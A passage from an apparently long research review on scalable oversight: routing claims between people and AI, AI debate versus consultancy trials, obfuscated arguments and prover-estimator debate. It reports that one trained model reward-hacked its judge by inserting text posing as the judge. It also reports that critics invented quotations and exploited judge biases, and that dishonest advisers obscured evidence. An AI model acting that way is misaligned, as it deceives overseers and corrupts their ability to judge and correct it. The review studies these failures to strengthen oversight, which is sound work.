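Agarwal and colleagues then tested this rule with new participants. People without AI help were right 68.9% of the time, and people who saw the AI's estimate for every statement were right 72.3% of the time. The AI alone would have scored 73.3%. Routing the uncertain statements to people raised accuracy to 74.7% when they didn't see the AI's estimates and 74.9% when they did. These last two figures are statistically indistinguishable, so nearly all of the benefit came from dividing the statements between people and the AI.

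When the AI was confident, people did worse than they would have by copying it. They trusted their own information too much: in the first stage, 29% of the statements they called certainly false were true. Jain and colleagues found over-reliance on AI, but under different conditions. Their raters saw verdicts with reasoning about sentences that were difficult for the AI, whereas the participants here saw only a probability and made their worst decisions when the AI was confident. Routing guards against both problems if the developer also hides the AI's verdicts, because people then can't overrule the AI where it is reliable or be persuaded by its mistakes where it isn't.

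### When people add something

The results of routing without any further AI help compare as follows:

| Study and material | AI alone | People alone | Routing | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jain and colleagues, sentences from chatbot answers | 87.7% | 80.6% | 89.3% | 1.6 points |
| Agarwal and colleagues, statements based on Wikipedia | 73.3% | 68.9% | 74.7% | 1.4 points |
| Xu and colleagues, factual search questions | 86.7% | 69.4% | 88.3% | 1.6 points |
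| Xu and colleagues, all domains | 68.9% | 49.9% | 69.3% | 0.4 points |

The AI was more accurate than people overall in every row, so overall accuracy doesn't explain why routing helped more with factual claims. The benefit of routing depends on how well people do on the claims the AI is unsure about. An AI may be unsure about a factual claim because it searched badly or found conflicting pages, and a person can often settle it by searching again. If the AI is unsure about a question from Humanity's Last Exam, the question is probably hard for everyone. The human majority got only 12.5% of those right.

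Research on other kinds of work fits this explanation. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 experiments. On average, people and AI together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them improved results where people were better than the AI and worsened results where the AI was better. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a continually updated review by AI agents, puts the average loss at 0.35 standard deviations. These averages cover many ways of working together, so they don't measure the effect of routing. But routing is meant to avoid such losses by giving people only the cases on which they are better than the AI.

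As AI raters improve, people will have less to add. Routing some questions to people can't raise accuracy by more than the AI's error rate, which was 12.3% for the 2025 rater and 1.7% for GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA Verified. The human majority on that set was right 81.7% of the time, so it would be very hard to find a group of questions on which those people beat the model.

### Human mistakes in the reference labels

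Small gains also depend heavily on how accurate the reference labels are. In the 2025 study, these labels were majority votes among three people trained in fact-checking. Jain and colleagues reviewed some of them and found them very accurate. But if a label repeated the crowd's mistake, a correct AI rating would have counted as an error.

Correcting one such label would take a point from the people and give one to the AI, narrowing the gap by two. People led the AI by about 30 on the 280 doubtful sentences, so 15 such labels, about 5% of the 280, would have been enough to produce the entire gain from routing.

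An error rate of that size is plausible. When Agarwal and colleagues reviewed 50 of their own statements, they disagreed with three of the labels and found another three statements too ambiguous or poorly documented to settle. Mistakes are also more likely on doubtful sentences than on a random sample, although only mistakes shared by the trained raters and the crowd would favour people. Findeis and colleagues avoided much of this problem by planting the errors themselves. Nobody seems to have tested routing on factual answers with planted errors, which would show whether people really judge the claims the AI doubts more accurately than it does.

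## Does debate help a rater who knows less than the debaters?

When Jain and colleagues showed raters two AI-written cases for opposite verdicts, the cases made no clear difference. Neither case included a rebuttal of the other, so raters had to spot any false statements on their own. In a debate, the two AIs answer each other, so each has a reason to point out the other's false statements. The rater still has to follow the criticism, but that may be much easier than finding the error.

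### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge unaided. In its simplest form, it is a game with five steps:

1. Two AIs see the same question.
2. Each gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements until they reach a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the AI that made the most useful true statements.
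5. The winner gains what the loser loses, and training makes each AI more likely to win.

The two AIs can be copies of one model that practises against itself, as Go programs do. After training, the developer can stop at the second step and use the answer. This training is meant to produce a model whose answers could survive a challenge.

The proposal depends on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a debater's best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible, because a good opponent would expose anything false. Irving and colleagues treat the premise as an empirical question, and the answer may differ between settings.

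They also argue that a debate can settle a question too big for the judge to check, such as how many primes there are in a long range. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims that there are 173 primes below 1,024. The true number is 172, but the judge has no time to test a thousand numbers. Her opponent, Bob, asks how many primes lie in each half of the range. Alice's two figures have to add up to 173, so at least one is too high. Bob picks that half and asks how many primes lie in each half of it. After ten rounds, Alice is left claiming that a single number is prime when it isn't. The judge only has to check the addition and test that number. If Alice's count had been right, she could have answered every question truthfully, and Bob would have had no way to win.

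In complexity theory, a judge who can do only quick calculations could use perfect debaters to answer any question in PSPACE, a very large class that includes perfect play in board games of limited length. The same judge could answer only questions in NP by checking one AI's answers, since NP covers questions whose answers come with a proof that is quick to check. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy because real debaters aren't perfect and real judges make mistakes even on small steps.

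The main experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used a computer program as the judge. The program had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two AIs competed to convince it by choosing which pixels to reveal.

### A debate about one claim

Suppose a model writes that the summit of Everest is the point on the Earth's surface farthest from its centre. A judge who remembers that Everest is the highest mountain would probably accept the claim.

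The first debater defends the claim by saying that Everest rises 8,849 metres above sea level, over 200 metres more than any other mountain. The second replies that sea level is the wrong place to measure from. The Earth bulges at the equator, so the sea is farther from the centre there, and Chimborazo, a 6,263-metre volcano in Ecuador, stands almost on the equator. The first debater answers that the bulge is tiny, about a third of one percent of the Earth's radius.

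The second debater accepts that figure and calculates that sea level is about 21 kilometres farther from the Earth's centre at the equator than at the poles (a third of one percent of 6,378 kilometres), which is more than twice the height of Everest. Between the equator and Everest's latitude, the difference is about 4.7 kilometres. Chimborazo is only 2.6 kilometres lower than Everest, so its summit is about 2.1 kilometres farther from the centre.

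The judge now knows that the claim depends on comparing two distances, which they might not have thought of on their own. They can also see that the first debater's last reply was accurate but misleading, because they can do the multiplication themselves. The 4.7 kilometres figure is harder for them to check. If the first debater had insisted that it was 1.7, the judge could not have chosen between the two numbers without looking one up.

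The judge also has to be persuaded by the better argument and not by how it is presented. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 369 people in which techniques such as jargon and extra length together shifted verdicts by 8.6 points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

### Trials with hidden stories

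In early trials from 2022, Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments helped judges answer questions from QuALITY, a set of difficult reading questions about long stories. People wrote the arguments, and the judges had only a short time to look at the story. Neither one nor two turns of argument significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used the same kind of question but hid the story from the judge. Two people who could read the story debated the answer and showed the judge short quotations from the text. The judge could ask them questions and decided when to stop. The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which a single adviser argued for an assigned answer that was wrong half the time, and the judge questioned the adviser.

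Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies (p = 0.04). The debates were also about a third shorter than the consultancies. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the team attributed the change from the 2022 results to longer debates, questions from the judge, and a wider gap in knowledge, since the earlier judges could read part of the story.

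Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when AIs replaced the human debaters and advisers. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy, which is not a significant difference. The AIs of 2023 were much worse debaters than the people.

The judges' errors suggest why skill at arguing might matter. Michael and colleagues traced 46% of the errors in human debates to a mistake by the honest debater, and 52% of the errors in human consultancies to an adviser who obscured the relevant evidence. A more skilled honest debater should make fewer mistakes, but a more skilled adviser should be better at obscuring evidence. If so, as AIs got better at arguing, judges would become more accurate with debate and less accurate with consultancy.

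Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this prediction. They again hid the story from the judges, but used AIs as the debaters. Each question had two possible answers, and each debate lasted three rounds, with at most 900 words in total. A program marked the quotations that matched the story, and the researchers told the judges to trust only those.

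The researchers recruited 30 human judges and kept 21 after a training and test phase. They selected people by how well they agreed with each other and explained their verdicts, without looking at who had been right. The judges then scored as follows, with AI judges for comparison:

| What the judge had | Human judges | AI judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question and answers only | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
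| Debate | 88% | 76% |

People who can read the stories score at least 89% on questions like these, so debate made up for most of the accuracy the human judges lost by not being able to read the stories.

Khan and colleagues varied how persuasive the AI debaters were by having a model write several versions of each argument. A second model that couldn't see the story picked the most convincing version. They built 20 debaters in this and similar ways and ran a tournament between them, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for the better debaters. When copies of the same debater faced each other, the judge was more accurate if that debater was more persuasive.

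In consultancy, by contrast, as advisers became more persuasive, they gained more when arguing for wrong answers than for right ones, and the judge's accuracy fell. Michael and colleagues had predicted this, although the evidence for the trend comes mainly from AI judges. It also comes from selecting among finished arguments, and training a model to win could change its arguments much more than selection does.

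### COVID-19 and climate claims

Few judges have strong opinions about the plot of an unfamiliar science fiction story, but many people have them about COVID-19. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) took 121 COVID-19 claims from a collection that experts had checked against journal articles. One was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks.

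Half of the 68 judges, chosen from 650 candidates, had mainstream views on COVID-19 and half had sceptical ones. The debaters and advisers were copies of GPT-4o that could read and cite relevant sources. Judges gave a verdict before and after taking part in three rounds of debate or consultancy. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

| Judges | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after |
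| --- | --- | --- |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Judges with mainstream views were 15.2 points more accurate after debates than after consultancies. For sceptical judges, the gap was only 4.7 points and was not statistically significant. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The gaps differed because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges somewhat more accurate.

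Much of the damage came from advisers who talked judges out of correct verdicts. Mainstream judges abandoned a correct verdict in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates. It isn't clear why sceptical judges resisted a single adviser better, and the difference between the groups could be partly chance. A direct test of whether debate's advantage depended on the judge's prior views was not significant (p = 0.13).

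Debate also made the judges' confidence more informative. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates. After consultancies, where they heard from a single adviser, they scored 0.335, which is worse than if they had always said 50%.

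The final version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* added claims about climate change. Debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two subjects. The 10-point lead came from the COVID-19 trial, so the lead was smaller on the climate claims.

### How hard is consultancy to beat?

Judges scored about ten points higher with debate than with consultancy in the human debates of 2023, in the trial by Khan and colleagues, and on the COVID-19 claims. How impressive this gain is depends on the consultancy baseline. In consultancy, the judge hears only one adviser, who argues for a false answer half the time, so a judge who trusts the adviser completely will score 50%.

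Chatbots usually do much better than that. If an adviser is right a share $p$ of the time, the judge's accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = p\,r + (1-p)\,w$$

Here $r$ is the judge's accuracy when the adviser is right, and $w$ is the judge's accuracy when the adviser is wrong. Michael and colleagues found that dishonest advisers fooled judges 40% of the time, so $w$ was 60%. Overall accuracy was 74%, which implies that $r$ was about 88%. The figures for the COVID-19 trial follow from its published counts.

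| Trial | $r$ | $w$ | Debate accuracy | Adviser accuracy at which consultancy matches debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 88% | 60% | 84% | 86% |
| Rahman and colleagues, COVID-19 claims | 84% | 37% | 70% | 70% |

With an adviser that was right 80% of the time, the judges in the COVID-19 trial would have scored about 75% in consultancies, five points more than they did with debate. They would have scored 80% by copying the adviser. The 75% estimate assumes that the judges would have behaved the same way with a more accurate adviser. They would probably have trusted it more, which would have made them more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

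The hidden-story trials have the same problem. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, an AI judge that could read the whole story was right 92.5% of the time. People judging debates were right 88% of the time, so they would probably have done better by copying that AI's answers. This doesn't invalidate the experiment, which was meant to simulate a judge with no trustworthy source to copy. But it means the trial can't show whether debate produces better labels than deferring to the model.

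### Open consultancy

In open consultancy, the AI argues for the answer it would choose, which is close to how people already use chatbots. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

The term comes from Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, who described a more demanding version in 2024. In it, a model picks a side and justifies it, an evaluator estimates how likely that side is to be correct, and this estimate is the model's reward in training. According to Recchia and colleagues, Roger considers the training important because it makes the baseline stronger. Debate would then have to beat an adviser trained to convince judges. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) uses the term more loosely,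 for a model that picks its own side without this training.

Recchia and colleagues used the looser version when they showed freelancers GPT-4's answers. In the 2026 version of their paper, they wrote that they were "not aware of any publicly reported test" in which an oversight procedure had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model. They recommend open consultancy as a baseline for future trials. They hadn't tested a debate of several turns themselves, so their results don't show that such a debate would do worse than open consultancy.

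Their observation still seems to hold for debate at the end of 2026. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that debate helped human judges and consultancy didn't, but their consultant, too, was assigned the answers it argued for. Elasky and colleagues compared debate with an AI that defended its own answer, but used AI models as judges.

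The nearest thing to an exception comes from a study by Jain and colleagues, which didn't test debate. Raters did better with search results and quotations alone than when they also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts. The latter setup resembles a written open consultancy, but the raters couldn't question the AI, and the researchers had picked sentences it was unsure about. On sentences where the AI was confident, raters would have found it hard to do better than by copying its verdict.

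### The case for the original baseline

Researchers who assign half the advisers a wrong answer know that real models are right more often. Kenton and colleagues describe this set-up as a worst case of RLHF, in which human raters can't tell correct answers from incorrect ones. They explained on the Alignment Forum that they were more interested in the feedback an adviser would get in training than in how often the adviser was right.

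For that purpose, the even split is useful. With half the answers true, ten points of accuracy add 0.2 to the training signal $J$:

| Trial | $J$ with consultancy | $J$ with debate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Khan and colleagues | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Rahman and colleagues, COVID-19 claims | 0.20 | 0.40 |

In open consultancy, a judge can score well while giving a useless signal. A judge who accepts every answer from a model that is right 95% of the time scores 95%, even though $J$ is zero. With assigned answers, the same judge would score 50%, and the problem would be obvious.

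An even split also provides enough wrong answers to study, as Recchia and colleagues acknowledge. If the adviser in the COVID-19 trial had been right 95% of the time, it would have argued for something false in only about 22 of the 448 consultancies. Average accuracy is not the only thing that matters, because an adviser that is usually right might still mislead people on a few important questions.

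The choice of baseline therefore depends on what the ratings are for. A developer who wants correct labels for a finished model's answers should compare debate with open consultancy and with the model's own verdicts, and the published trials with people give little reason to expect debate to do better once the model is right 90% of the time. A developer who wants a training signal has more reason to consider debate, though a ten-point lead matters less than how the rater's accuracy changes as the model learns to persuade. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, more persuasive advisers lowered an AI judge's accuracy towards 50%, where $J$ is zero, while more persuasive debaters raised it.

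Part of debate's lead over consultancy may also come from hearing both sides. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* used a baseline called double consultancy to separate this effect from the effect of the debaters' replies. The judge reads two advisers' cases for opposite answers, but the advisers never see or answer each other's arguments. Double consultancy was the strongest baseline in that paper, which used an AI judge. In experiments with people by Recchia and colleagues and by Jain and colleagues, reading two unanswered cases did little for overall accuracy. This is weak evidence that replies matter, because those experiments used different questions and models from the debate trials.

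## What must the judge be able to check for debate to work?

In the hidden-story trials, the debaters could read a text that the judges couldn't, a setup researchers call information asymmetry. The judges' better scores could therefore have two explanations. The debaters may have exposed each other's bad arguments, or they may just have quoted passages that settled the question. If debate works mainly by delivering evidence, a developer could show raters the relevant passages instead, which costs less and had already helped the raters in the study by Jain and colleagues.

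### Debate without a hidden text

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* reports a large early test from 2024, with AI models as judges. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters. The same model and three weaker ones judged, answering two-choice questions from nine datasets. In three of these, only the debaters could read an article that contained the answer. In the other six, which included maths, logic and graduate-level science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

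When the article was hidden from the judges, every judge except the weakest did better after a debate than when answering alone. But the judges did better still when they could read the article themselves.

Debate helped little when there was no hidden article. On the text questions, GPT-3.5 did slightly better after a debate than when it answered directly (p = 0.037), and Gemini 1.0 Pro's improvement was not statistically significant. The weakest judge and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself, both did worse with debate. Cutting the debates from three turns to one made no significant difference.

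A large part of debate's early success probably came from giving judges evidence. The 2024 paper argues that hidden-text experiments can't fully test the advantages that theory predicts for debate, and Carro and colleagues repeat the point. The test was also limited because nobody had trained the models to debate or to judge debates, and the judges' ordinary training probably favoured answering questions directly.

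Debate looked like a better training signal than open consultancy. In open consultancy, the AI was about as convincing to judges when its answer was wrong as when it was right, which puts $J$ close to zero. When an opponent challenged the AI, judges did somewhat worse if its answer was right and much better if it was wrong.

### A critic that is free to agree

In 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested newer models with a different kind of debate. One AI, the proposer, solves a problem, and another, the critic, reads the solution and decides whether to agree with it. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The judge sees the whole problem and solution, so the critic can't help by revealing hidden text. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

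The experiment tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge on programming problems and abstract grid puzzles, but not on factual questions.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which penalises a judge for giving nearly every solution the same verdict. For each verdict, "correct" and "incorrect",

$$F_1 = \frac{2h}{2h + f + m}$$

Here $h$ is the number of solutions that correctly got the verdict, $f$ is the number that wrongly got it, and $m$ is the number that should have got it but didn't. Macro-F1 is the average of the two verdicts' F1 scores.

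Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge who accepts all 100 is right 70% of the time, but the judge's $F_1$ is 0.82 for "correct" and zero for "incorrect", so the macro-F1, which is the average of the two, is 0.41. A judge who accepts 60 of the correct solutions and 10 of the incorrect ones is right 80% of the time and has a macro-F1 of 0.76.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) added three pairings on maths problems in a June 2026 update. The table gives macro-F1 multiplied by 100.

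| Task | Debater, judge | Solution only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
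| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

In three of the original five pairings, the judge scored 14 to 16 points higher with debate than with consultancy. One of these gains, on code, shrank to 7 points when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt. The other two pairings showed no significant effect.

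The maths results look weaker when the baseline is a judge who sees only the solution. In consultancy, hearing the proposer defend its work lowered the judges' scores by 7 to 11 points, so debate could beat consultancy just by lowering scores less. The gpt-oss judge scored about 6 points higher with debate than with consultancy, but no higher than when it read only the solution.

A commenter on the update objected that macro-F1 might favour debate unfairly. When half the solutions are correct, a judge who guesses at random scores about 0.50 if it accepts half of them but 0.40 if it accepts 90%. Consultancy makes judges accept more solutions, so it could score worse for this reason alone. Elasky and colleagues replied with other measures, including $J$. Their figures imply that debate raised $J$ by 0.26 to 0.29 in the three original pairings that benefited, and it raised accuracy by 8 to 11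 points. The choice of macro-F1 therefore doesn't explain debate's advantage in those pairings.

### Checking the critic or copying it

Nearly all the benefit in those pairings came from the critic's first message. Judges who saw only that message reached the same verdict as judges of the full debate 94–99% of the time. They improved mostly by accepting fewer wrong solutions (down 7 to 10 percentage points), and they rejected correct solutions about as often as before.

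The critics in these pairings could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could when it saw only the solution. The judges also tested the critic's points, for instance by working through an example. Elasky and colleagues reviewed samples of correct verdicts reached after a debate and found that these judges did some checking of their own in at least 91% of them.

The judges that didn't benefit did less of their own checking after a debate than after consultancy. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 82% of the reviewed verdicts after consultancy but in only 31% after a debate, where it tended to summarise what each side had said. For the smallest Qwen judge, the figure fell from 67% to 53%. Their critics were also no better than the judges at classifying solutions. A better critic and a more careful judge always occurred together, so this experiment can't show which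 mattered more, and five pairings is a small sample.

Even the judges that benefited may not have been very independent of the critic. Their final scores were within three points of the critic's own, so a developer could have used the critic's verdicts directly and lost little. In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall (the share of solutions of a given kind that it labels correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Some of this drop is unavoidable, since critics make more mistakes on harder problems. But Elasky and colleagues say the judges were probably often accepting the critic's verdicts without checking them.

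A model can check an objection to a program or a puzzle by working through it, but the judge needs a source to settle a disputed date.

### When a little checking does harm

In another 2026 experiment, judges could check a source only by asking a few questions about it. An AI wrote page-long descriptions of three fictional worlds, along with 106 questions about them. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, which could read the descriptions, argued for the right and wrong answers. The judge couldn't read the descriptions, but after the debate it could ask an oracle (another copy of the same model) a fixed number of questions about whether the text supported a statement. The oracle answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

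The table shows how often the dishonest debater won. Each figure comes from 318 debates, except the one for 20 questions, which comes from 39.

| Judge | No questions | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | – |

The larger judge made more than four times as many mistakes with one question to the oracle as with none. In most cases where checking turned a right verdict into a wrong one, the judge had asked about a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater, and the oracle had answered "no". For example, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text reported the payment and didn't mention a dispute, so the oracle should have answered "not addressed", but it answered "no", and the judge counted that against the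 honest debater.

The smaller judge more often asked the oracle about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, and it gave the debater credit when the oracle confirmed the statement. Suppose the question is whether a blockade strengthened or weakened a country's economy, and the dishonest debater says that the country lost its supply of tin. The oracle confirms this, but the country would have lost its tin whether its economy later grew or shrank, so the confirmation isn't evidence for either side. A confirmed fact should change the judge's mind only if it is more likely under one answer than under the other.

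With more questions, one misleading answer matters less. The score for 20 questions fits this explanation, but 39 debates are too few to show that 20 questions were better than none. The test was also easy for the larger judge, which was right 98% of the time without knowing anything about the worlds, perhaps because the wrong answers sounded less plausible. Still, a person who has time to look up one statement from a debate could easily make both mistakes. A developer who gives raters a search tool should probably also teach them to ask which statement the verdict depends on.

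### How little a judge could check in principle

In theory, the debaters can find that statement for the judge. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest number of bits, or single yes-or-no facts, that a judge has to read to reach the right verdict.

Suppose Alice writes out a calculation with a million steps, each of which combines two earlier bits into a new one. Bob points to one step and says it is wrong. The judge reads the number of that step, which takes 20 bits because $2^{20}$ is just over a million. The judge then reads Alice's result for the step and its two inputs, and checks whether they fit together. That makes 23 bits. For a calculation with $s$ steps, the judge needs at most

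$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits. Doubling the length of the calculation adds only one bit to the judge's work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better: if the answer depends on all $n$ bits of the input, the judge has to read at least about $\log_2 n$ of them. They show that any question an efficient debate can settle needs only this kind of logarithmic checking.

The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find Alice's mistake. It also assumes that the judge gets every step right. Factual disputes rarely end in steps small enough for that. For example, a specialist may need some time to decide whether a clinical trial supports a sentence about a drug.

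### Arguments with a mistake nobody can find

Real debaters can't always find the mistake. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes "obfuscated arguments," in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither knows which step is at fault.

Their simplest example uses prime numbers. In the prime-counting debate in the previous section, Bob could count the primes himself, so he always knew which half of the range to challenge. Now suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Bob can quickly test the number and learn that it isn't prime. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them would take far too long.

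Alice divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. One of the ten claims is false. Bob has to challenge one and can only guess, so he has a 10% chance of picking it. If Alice splits the chosen range into ten twice more, his chance of picking the range with the factor every time is one in a thousand, so the judge almost always sees Alice's claims survive.

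The judge can't just distrust every long argument, because an honest debater sometimes needs one too. A dishonest opponent can then claim that the argument contains a mistake that is too hard to find. Whether the argument is sound or flawed, the judge sees one debater defending it and another saying it is wrong.

Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to recognise the trick with factors. They were more worried by their trials with human debaters, who built similar arguments about physics problems, such as one about a ball on a string. To build such an argument, a debater picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong, then defends that claim with another chosen the same way, and so on. Barnes and Christiano give worked examples but no figures for how often judges were fooled, so we don't know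 how common the problem would be in debates about ordinary facts.

They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for mistakes, or if it would take many mistakes to overturn it. If one false step among 1,000 ruins an argument, a judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding it. If an argument fails only when at least a quarter of its steps are false, the same 20 checks will catch a failed argument more than 99% of the time.

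### Betting on where the mistake is

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, designed a debate in which Bob doesn't have to find the mistake. It works as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, gives an answer and breaks her argument into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each claim is to be true.
3. Alice picks one claim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low.
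4. They repeat the process for that claim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

Alice gains when she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and she gains more when the error is larger. Bob loses the same amount that she gains.

In the example with ten ranges, Bob can say that exactly one claim is false and that each is 90% likely to be true. If Alice picks a claim at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 when the claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. On average she gets

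$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0$$

Bob admits that he doesn't know where the mistake is, and Alice can't take advantage of this because she doesn't know either. He can still assign the whole argument a near-zero probability of being correct.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that limits her to roughly this profit without needing vastly more computing power than she has. To show that an honest Alice wins, they must assume that she knows the answers to her own smaller claims and that her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the smaller claims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each smaller claim changes with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion can change with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$, where a small $\rho$ means a stable argument.

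They illustrate this with the claim that most studies find a drug effective. Suppose 200 of 300 studies do. To overturn the majority, critics would have to discredit a quarter of the 200, so $\rho$ is 4. A proof that needs all 200 of its steps is much less stable. A single error ruins it, so $\rho$ is 200.

Many factual claims rest on several independent sources and should be fairly stable, but a claim that depends on one archive document or on a chain of legal rules may not be. The method rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. Buhl and colleagues describe this as returning no answer, which makes the method less useful but doesn't reward a false answer.

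The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so a judge may still reward a wrong answer on any particular one. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but it builds that strategy using the true answers, so it doesn't show that ordinary training would find one. The bound on Bob's computation grows very fast with the number of claims per round, increasing about 65,000-fold from five claims to ten. A July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the original definition of stability. The paper reports no experiments with language models.

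### What happens when the debaters train to win

The AI debaters in the experiments above hadn't been trained against their judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style maths problems, with a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. In the baseline, the judge read each solution and decided whether its final answer was right. In the debate version, the judge also read a short critique. The same model wrote the solutions and the critiques, and a critique got a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

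| Training signal | Best accuracy on new problems |
| --- | --- |
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The gain of about two points closed 45% of the gap to training on correct answers. The critic's effect later in training matters more. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the model's accuracy fell. The model had learned to add comments in which it posed as the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. This helps a developer without an answer key, who can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so doesn't know when to stop training.

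Debaters can also learn to exploit a judge's biases. In early runs, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, so the team had to limit critiques to 50 to 150 words. Kenton and colleagues expect this kind of exploitation unless developers restrict the debaters, but acknowledge that a short critique may leave too little room to explain a subtle mistake.

The team then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. A single critique worked less well, because the critic often made up quotations or errors, and the judge believed them. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy nearly back to the level the normal judge had reached with one critique. Elasky and colleagues had found no benefit from replies, but their debaters hadn't trained against the judge. Replies may become useful once critics have learned to make false claims that the judge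 believes.

The judge in this experiment could still solve about two thirds of the problems itself, and it could check a critic's quotations against the full problem. A rater who reads a made-up quotation from a medical journal would have to find the article to check it.

The judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and even a valid criticism didn't always settle that, because a solution can reach the right answer through a bad step. After the critic exposed a bad step, the judge often had to work out the answer again. Raters of factual claims face the same difficulty when a critic shows that a claim rests on an unreliable source, since the claim may still be true.

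## When does pooling raters beat relying on one expert?

A developer could ask several ordinary raters about the same claim and combine their answers, instead of using critiques or debates to improve one rater's verdict. This may cost less than hiring an expert, and it could be more accurate if the raters' mistakes cancel out. The mathematical argument for pooling dates back to 1785.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

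The French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet considered a group that votes on a question with two possible answers, such as whether a defendant is guilty. In his jury theorem, each of $n$ voters is right with the same probability $p$, and their mistakes are independent. If $n$ is odd, the majority is right with probability

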